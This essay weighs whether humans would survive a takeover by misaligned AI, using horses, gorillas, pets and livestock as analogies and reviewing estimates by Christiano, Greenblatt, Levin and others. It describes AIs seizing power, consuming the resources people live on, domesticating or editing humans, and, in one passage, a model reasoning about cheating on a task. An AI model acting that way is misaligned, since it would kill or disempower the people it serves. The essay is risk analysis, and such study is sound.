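Lowenstein presents the collapse in horse numbers as a "proof of concept" for existential risk from AI, and argues that neither trade nor competition among superintelligent AIs is likely to protect humans. An AI with its own goals, and no particular aim of helping people, would have a strong incentive to use the resources they live on for something else. Lowenstein says people were fond of horses, but not enough to keep setting aside huge amounts of land for their feed.

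The history of farming suggests why competition among AIs might not help humans. American farmers competed with one another, and a farmer who kept his horses out of loyalty had higher costs than a neighbour with a tractor. An AI that set land aside for humans could be at a similar disadvantage against its rivals. Competition would help people who owned something several AIs wanted, since the AIs would have to bid for it, but only if the AIs respected that ownership.

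This seems a good argument that an economy can turn against a population it has long supported. It is a weaker argument for extinction, because the United States still had about 3 million horses and mules at the lowest point. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond to this objection in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a collapse on the scale of the horse's would be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. They also think people would have kept even fewer horses if they could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper, more loving and more fun to ride.

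In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, some horses survived because they remained useful and others because people happened to love them. They argue that humans couldn't remain useful to a superintelligence, for the same reason Soares gives against relying on trade. Human survival would then depend entirely on whether AI cared about people.

They describe the fate of horses as a "massive upsurge in death", which the slaughter figures only partly support. Their argument about usefulness is convincing for an AI that can build anything it likes, but less so for the period before such an AI exists, when keeping human workers might still be cheaper than replacing them. That period could be long enough for people to arrange some other protection, or to lose what they have.

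### Surviving horses and useful bees

People who expect humans to survive can point to the later recovery of horses. Kilby dates the low point to the 1950s and finds a steady rise since then, as horses became companions and recreational animals. The 9.2 million horses in 2003 were about a third of the 1920 total, which also includes mules. Horses had lost most of their economic value, but the population recovered a good part of its numbers because enough people enjoyed having them and could afford to keep them. For humans, the equivalent would be an AI that was rich and liked having people around, and we can't infer from the history of horses whether to expect one.

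Humans could probably wipe out bees, which sting, but people have a selfish reason to protect them because farmers need them to pollinate crops. An AI might likewise keep humans for some service that was hard to replace, or in case they became useful later. But anyone could have said the same about horses in 1900. Bees have this protection only until something else pollinates crops more cheaply, and AI companies are working hard to replace human labour of nearly every kind.

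### What people have that horses lacked

Brynjolfsson and McAfee say that Leontief missed several important differences between humans and horses. People can own capital, vote and revolt, and they want the company of other people. (Leontief had mentioned voting in 1979 and 1983.) Brynjolfsson and McAfee point to Alaska as a model of how income from capital could replace wages. Residents there voted two to one for a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue, and in 2014 it paid each eligible resident $1,884. But they admit that people own capital very unequally, citing an estimate that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth in 2014. DeLong worries about people who own no property and might find that their work no longer earns them enough to live on.

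The desire for human company is a reason to expect some paid work to last. Albrecht calculates that even if AI took over 85% of the economy, workers would still receive at least 4.5% of all income, provided human labour made up at least 30% of the value of everything else. That share could provide a comfortable living in a much richer economy, unless land and energy prices had risen just as fast.

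Albrecht takes seriously an objection from Philip Trammell, who argues that AI will keep inventing new goods to compete with human services. Trammell compares this to original Coca-Cola, whose share of the soda market fell from half to less than a fifth as new drinks appeared. A more basic limit of Albrecht's calculation is that it assumes the money belongs to people who like dealing with other people. If AI systems controlled most of the spending, they might not have that preference.

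*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) gives a more technical reason for optimism. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes only if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. Tabarrok argues that engines were roughly a hundred times better than horses at everything, whereas AI is far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others, which leaves room for people to specialise. He adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology to become more productive, and that they own the AI systems and will spend much of the proceeds on things that people make.

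Tabarrok's description of engines fits the tractors of 1960 much better than those of 1915, which could plough but not cultivate. Horses and tractors were imperfect substitutes for decades, while engineers removed the tractor's limitations one by one. Tabarrok concedes that specialising raises people's output but doesn't guarantee higher wages, because the price of what they make could fall faster than their output rises. He also reports that two of his critics, Matthew Barnett and Zvi Mowshowitz, accept that human work would keep some value but think it might be worth less than the cost of staying alive.

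The most reassuring forecast covers a much shorter period. In January 2026, the Goldman Sachs analysts Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong estimated that AI could automate 25% of work hours in the United States but would displace only 6–7% of jobs while companies adopt it. As Edwards reports, they expect unemployment to rise by about 0.6 percentage points at its peak, or a million people. They note that only 40% of workers are in occupations that existed 85 years ago, and expect AI to create new occupations too. The forecast may well be right, but it is about jobs in an economy that people still run. Horses also found new work while railways were spreading, and lost it once engines could do those jobs too.

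People also control their own reproduction, whereas horse owners decided how many foals to breed. Humanity therefore wouldn't shrink just because someone else had no use for the next generation, although people who couldn't afford children might have fewer.

Gradual disempowerment would weaken several of these protections. Votes and strikes would count for less once governments and employers no longer needed the people voting and striking. A revolt would be harder to win against machines that never defect. Shares and land titles have value only as long as courts and police enforce them, so the right to own capital is only as secure as those institutions.

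The wish for human company would probably last longest, because it depends on people themselves. Even without votes or shares, people could keep teaching, nursing and cooking for one another, and they wouldn't need AI as a customer. But they would need land, water and energy. Between 1915 and 1960, American horses and mules lost the use of 88 million acres of cropland because farmers had found better uses for it.

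## Reserves, pets and farm animals: survival that depends on another species' wishes

People keep most of America's remaining horses because they enjoy them, and many other animals survive because people want them to. But people want different things from different species. They protect gorillas in the wild, and those in a well-guarded park live much as their ancestors did. Dogs, kept for company, get affection and veterinary care, but people have bred them into something quite unlike a wolf. Cattle, raised for meat and milk, vastly outnumber gorillas, but they live and die on a schedule that suits the farmer.

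### Gorillas under protection

Mountain gorillas show that a stronger species can rescue a weaker one it has nearly destroyed. Barely 250 were left in the 1970s and 1980s, as farming and logging shrank their habitat, according to The Guardian's *Gorillas on the rise*. The latest complete total is 1,063, which Virunga National Park's *A recent survey shows continued growth* breaks down into 604 in the Virunga Massif, a chain of volcanoes where Congo, Rwanda and Uganda meet, and 459 in and around Uganda's Bwindi forest. In 2018, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) moved mountain gorillas from critically endangered to endangered on its Red List of threatened species.

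That total is already old, since it combines counts from 2015 and 2018. IGCP, a coalition of three conservation groups, announced a new count at Bwindi in *Landmark census of great apes in Bwindi, Uganda launched* (2025). A Ugandan wildlife official has since said that preliminary data show growth, but the final results weren't ready when Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) appeared on 1 October. Some of the recorded growth may only reflect better counting, because earlier sweeps of Bwindi probably missed several groups, according to The Conversation's *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild*.

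Their close relatives nearby, the Grauer's (or eastern lowland) gorillas of eastern Congo, have done much worse. They numbered about 16,900 in the mid-1990s. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *New Study Offers Hope for Critically Endangered Gorillas* puts them at 6,800, up from an earlier estimate of 3,800. The higher estimate comes from wider surveys, and the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund's *New study suggests there may be more Grauer's gorillas than previously estimated* reports that the population has still fallen by roughly 60%. The Wildlife Conservation Society blames insecurity and people moving into the remaining habitat. The IUCN's first assessment of the species' recovery found the same difference between the two subspecies, according to Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas*. Further west, bushmeat hunting and Ebola have severely cut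 lowland gorilla numbers. Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *Gorilla Numbers* lists every gorilla subspecies as endangered or critically endangered.

The difference between the two eastern subspecies seems to have more to do with people than with gorillas. Conservationists protected mountain gorillas through war and the Rwandan genocide, at what The Guardian calls "an enormous cost in money and human life". Communities near the mountain gorillas' habitat also get a share of the income from gorilla tourism, which gives them a reason to tolerate the animals. Grauer's gorillas had human sympathisers too, but the sympathisers couldn't keep conflict and settlers out of the forest.

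An AI that wanted humans to survive might have to restrain other AIs that had a use for the land, just as people who protect gorillas have to restrain other people. And the gorilla population that counts as a success story has only about a thousand animals, roughly the number of people in a large village.

### Companions and livestock

The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* uses dogs to argue that AI is more likely to domesticate humans than to drive them extinct. An AI that wanted to keep running would need people to pay for its servers and mend the cables that squirrels chew through. It would also expect that if it tried to kill people, they would fight back by wrecking computers or waging guerrilla war from the mountains for generations. So it would do better to reward humans who cooperated, and people would come to depend on it, much as fierce wolves became loyal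 companions.

The part about repairs, like the comparison of humans to oxygen-producing plants, holds only until robots can do the work. A pet dog keeps its place after it stops being useful because its owner has grown fond of it, but the essay gives no reason to expect an AI to grow fond of humans.

Farming can support much larger populations than affection does. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in absolute disempowerment to "cattle in an industrial farm", which depend for food and housing on systems they can neither understand nor influence. The comparison is about helplessness more than slaughter. People might even have some comforts in abundance, such as virtual worlds full of AI characters or drugs that produce pleasant moods. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that AI systems might treat individuals as a resource in cultural battles that those individuals barely understand.

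We can't judge whether cattle live well from how many are alive. A farmer needs them to gain weight or give milk, and can often produce more by spending less on their comfort. But farming is probably the least likely of these models to apply to humans, because it requires a product. A superintelligence could probably get anything a human body makes from another source, using fewer resources.

### The price of sparing humans

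If AI had no use for humans, their survival would depend on something closer to kindness. The best reason to think AI might spare them is that it would lose very little by doing so. In reply to Soares's argument that an indifferent AI would use up everything, Christiano guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Most of the loss from sparing them would come from delay, because an AI that kept the Earth habitable would have to hold back its industry. He thought this would slow it down by something more like a month than a year.

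A month matters so little to the AI because it could go on to use other stars and galaxies for billions of years. A month is about eight trillionths of ten billion years. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on many goals, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Even a billionth would be only $100,000 a year.

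Sparing humans might therefore require only slight kindness, meaning a small preference for respecting the wishes of weaker beings that already exist. Soares calls this "pseudokindness" because he thinks the ordinary word has too many other associations. But slight kindness might not stop an AI from killing people if it was at war with another AI, or if it was so weak that it had to carry out threats to make humans back down. This is partly why Christiano still puts the chance of billions of deaths at roughly 50%.

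### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) gives a more detailed breakdown. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already seized effectively all power, then estimates how likely people are to die from each of several causes.

| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
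| AI wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Not given (about 25% of people die on average) | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction.

To estimate the danger from industry, Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that AI would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. It might care about them, or it might expect someone else, such as an alien civilisation, to reward it for sparing them. He gives a 20% chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough, so the chance that it exists and is enough is around 70% (85% × 80% = 68%). He raises this estimate because AI might care about humans a lot, or might not want to expand quickly, and arrives at a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of people. He doesn't explain why he assigns 15 of those 25 percentage points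 to human extinction and the other 10 to outcomes where humanity survives.

The three extinction figures add up to 24%, and Greenblatt's overall estimate is about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people killed is therefore 25% + (75% × 35%), or about 51%, which he rounds to 50%.

The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that AI would care at least a little about people. One commenter couldn't justify more than 10–15%. With 15% instead, the chance that AI cares a little and that this is enough to protect people falls to 12%, and industry would probably kill most people in most takeovers.

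Greenblatt gives several reasons why a small motivation might fail. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would matter a great deal to it. Several AIs might be racing each other and unable to agree to slow down. Or an AI might never act on the motivation, just as people and organisations rarely get around to low-priority tasks, even those that would take very little time or money.

Another commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought that an AI that cares slightly wouldn't normally set aside a small share of its resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 doesn't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples, but buys only peaches. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, and an AI that mildly preferred to preserve the Earth might still prefer to have the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means being willing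 to give up that share, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The clarification is reasonable, but it makes the 85% harder to defend, since that figure now has to be the chance that AI cares enough to give up the share.

It also matters what Greenblatt counts as survival. An AI with a very small motivation to keep people alive might keep them in a shelter while it boils the oceans. Or it might scan their brains and run them as software, which could take closer to a trillionth of its resources than a billionth. Greenblatt doesn't count this as death if the people agree to it. He does count it as death if people are changed, without their informed consent, so drastically that they become someone very different.

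### Levin's disagreement

John Clark Levin expects more extreme outcomes. He gives a 29% chance that humans go extinct or a tiny fraction survive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These probabilities include futures without a takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89% of people to die.

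We can reproduce the 89% as (29 + 4) ÷ 37 by treating the first two groups as the takeovers and assuming that half of all people die in the second. If Levin calculated it this way, he left out takeovers in which nearly everyone survives, which slight kindness might produce. His figures also don't distinguish extinction from the survival of a tiny remnant.

Levin's main argument is that people would fight back if the oceans were boiling, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths down until they fail, and then deaths can rise very quickly. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh what it would lose by sparing humans, because today's systems often misbehave when they lapse into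 a delusional or malicious persona.

People drastically reduced the numbers of both eastern gorilla subspecies without wiping out either. But gorillas couldn't organise a resistance, so their history doesn't tell us much about how an AI would respond to human resistance.

### Preserved, but edited

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would care about humans in a way that helped them much. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, from the online material for their book, they describe conservation as a contingent human drive that an AI with its own strange goals probably wouldn't share. People also apply it selectively. They campaign for pandas while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out with little notice, and some would eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Screwworm larvae eat living animals, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people with advanced enough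 technology would at least make the larvae supply an anaesthetic. An AI with a similar drive might preserve humans but remove loneliness or music from their lives.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* applies the same reasoning to an AI that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including one for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, but they expect that AI wouldn't devote resources to this goal in the first place.

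Humans survive in many of these examples, so the examples give more reason to doubt that the future would be good than that humans would survive. But if humans were edited enough, the survivors might differ from people today as much as dogs differ from wolves, and it isn't obvious that humanity would have survived.

Christiano thinks this misdescribes kindness. When people try to help an animal and see that it hates the help, they normally try something else. Humans could also explain to an AI what they objected to, which screwworms can't do. He argues that humans, the only example we have of a smart mind, have a little of this kindness, so it's hard to justify near-certainty that AI would have none.

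One example is weak evidence, and Christiano finds one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly dumb, whereas developers keep training AI as it gets smarter, so training could eventually remove kindness if kindness was a serious disadvantage. Soares said that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than simply fulfil its desires. But the exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI would keep humans around and warp them instead of killing them.

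In a talk in December 2025, Joe Carlsmith gave a reason to expect AI's motives to be more humanlike than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. Developers train AI systems on a huge amount of human writing, so human concepts such as goodness are already available when later training shapes what the systems want. Evolution had nothing similar to build on, because the animals it selected had no concept of genetic fitness. Carlsmith added that turning AI systems into reasonable assistants hasn't been very hard so far. But he found it plausible that their motives will turn out to be alien, and showed an example in which a model's reasoning about whether to cheat on a task kept collapsing into strange repeated phrases.

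Humanlike motives in an AI would be only partly reassuring, because human motives also produced factory farms. Carlsmith says he wouldn't feel great about a human as all-powerful dictator of the universe. An AI that resembled people would probably be more likely to show some kindness towards weaker beings, but also more likely to have favourites and alter them to suit its tastes.

### Is life as a pet worth having?

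Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that humans might never regain control once computers had it, and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that being kept as pets would be a disaster even if the owner were kind.

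Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow the interests of those affected, as they themselves judge them. A kind owner may let a dog roam the house freely, but the dog has this freedom only while the owner allows it. Citizens can challenge a government's decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. They would have no such check on a superintelligence that could defeat any attempt to limit its power. Sparrow expects people to pander to it, as dogs do to their owners, and to struggle to plan while worrying about how it will react.

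The strongest objection is that people would seem to have nothing to fear from an AI guaranteed never to want to act against human interests. Sparrow admits that this case pushes ideas about freedom to their limits, but answers that people would still be subject to the AI's whims because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the AI were unable to act against them, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and warns that locking in its motives would be dangerous if its idea of human interests differed from people's own.

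This answer is only partly convincing. An AI that is certain never to want to harm people seems to differ very little in practice from one that can't want to. But his worry applies fully to a misaligned AI that has already taken power, because its human survivors would have neither guarantee.

Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets, and he doesn't argue that domination is worse than death. His main conclusion is that a serious risk of superintelligence should make us reconsider whether to research AI at all. It would be too late for people who had already lost control to make that choice. Many of them would probably still prefer a safe and comfortable life as a pet to death.
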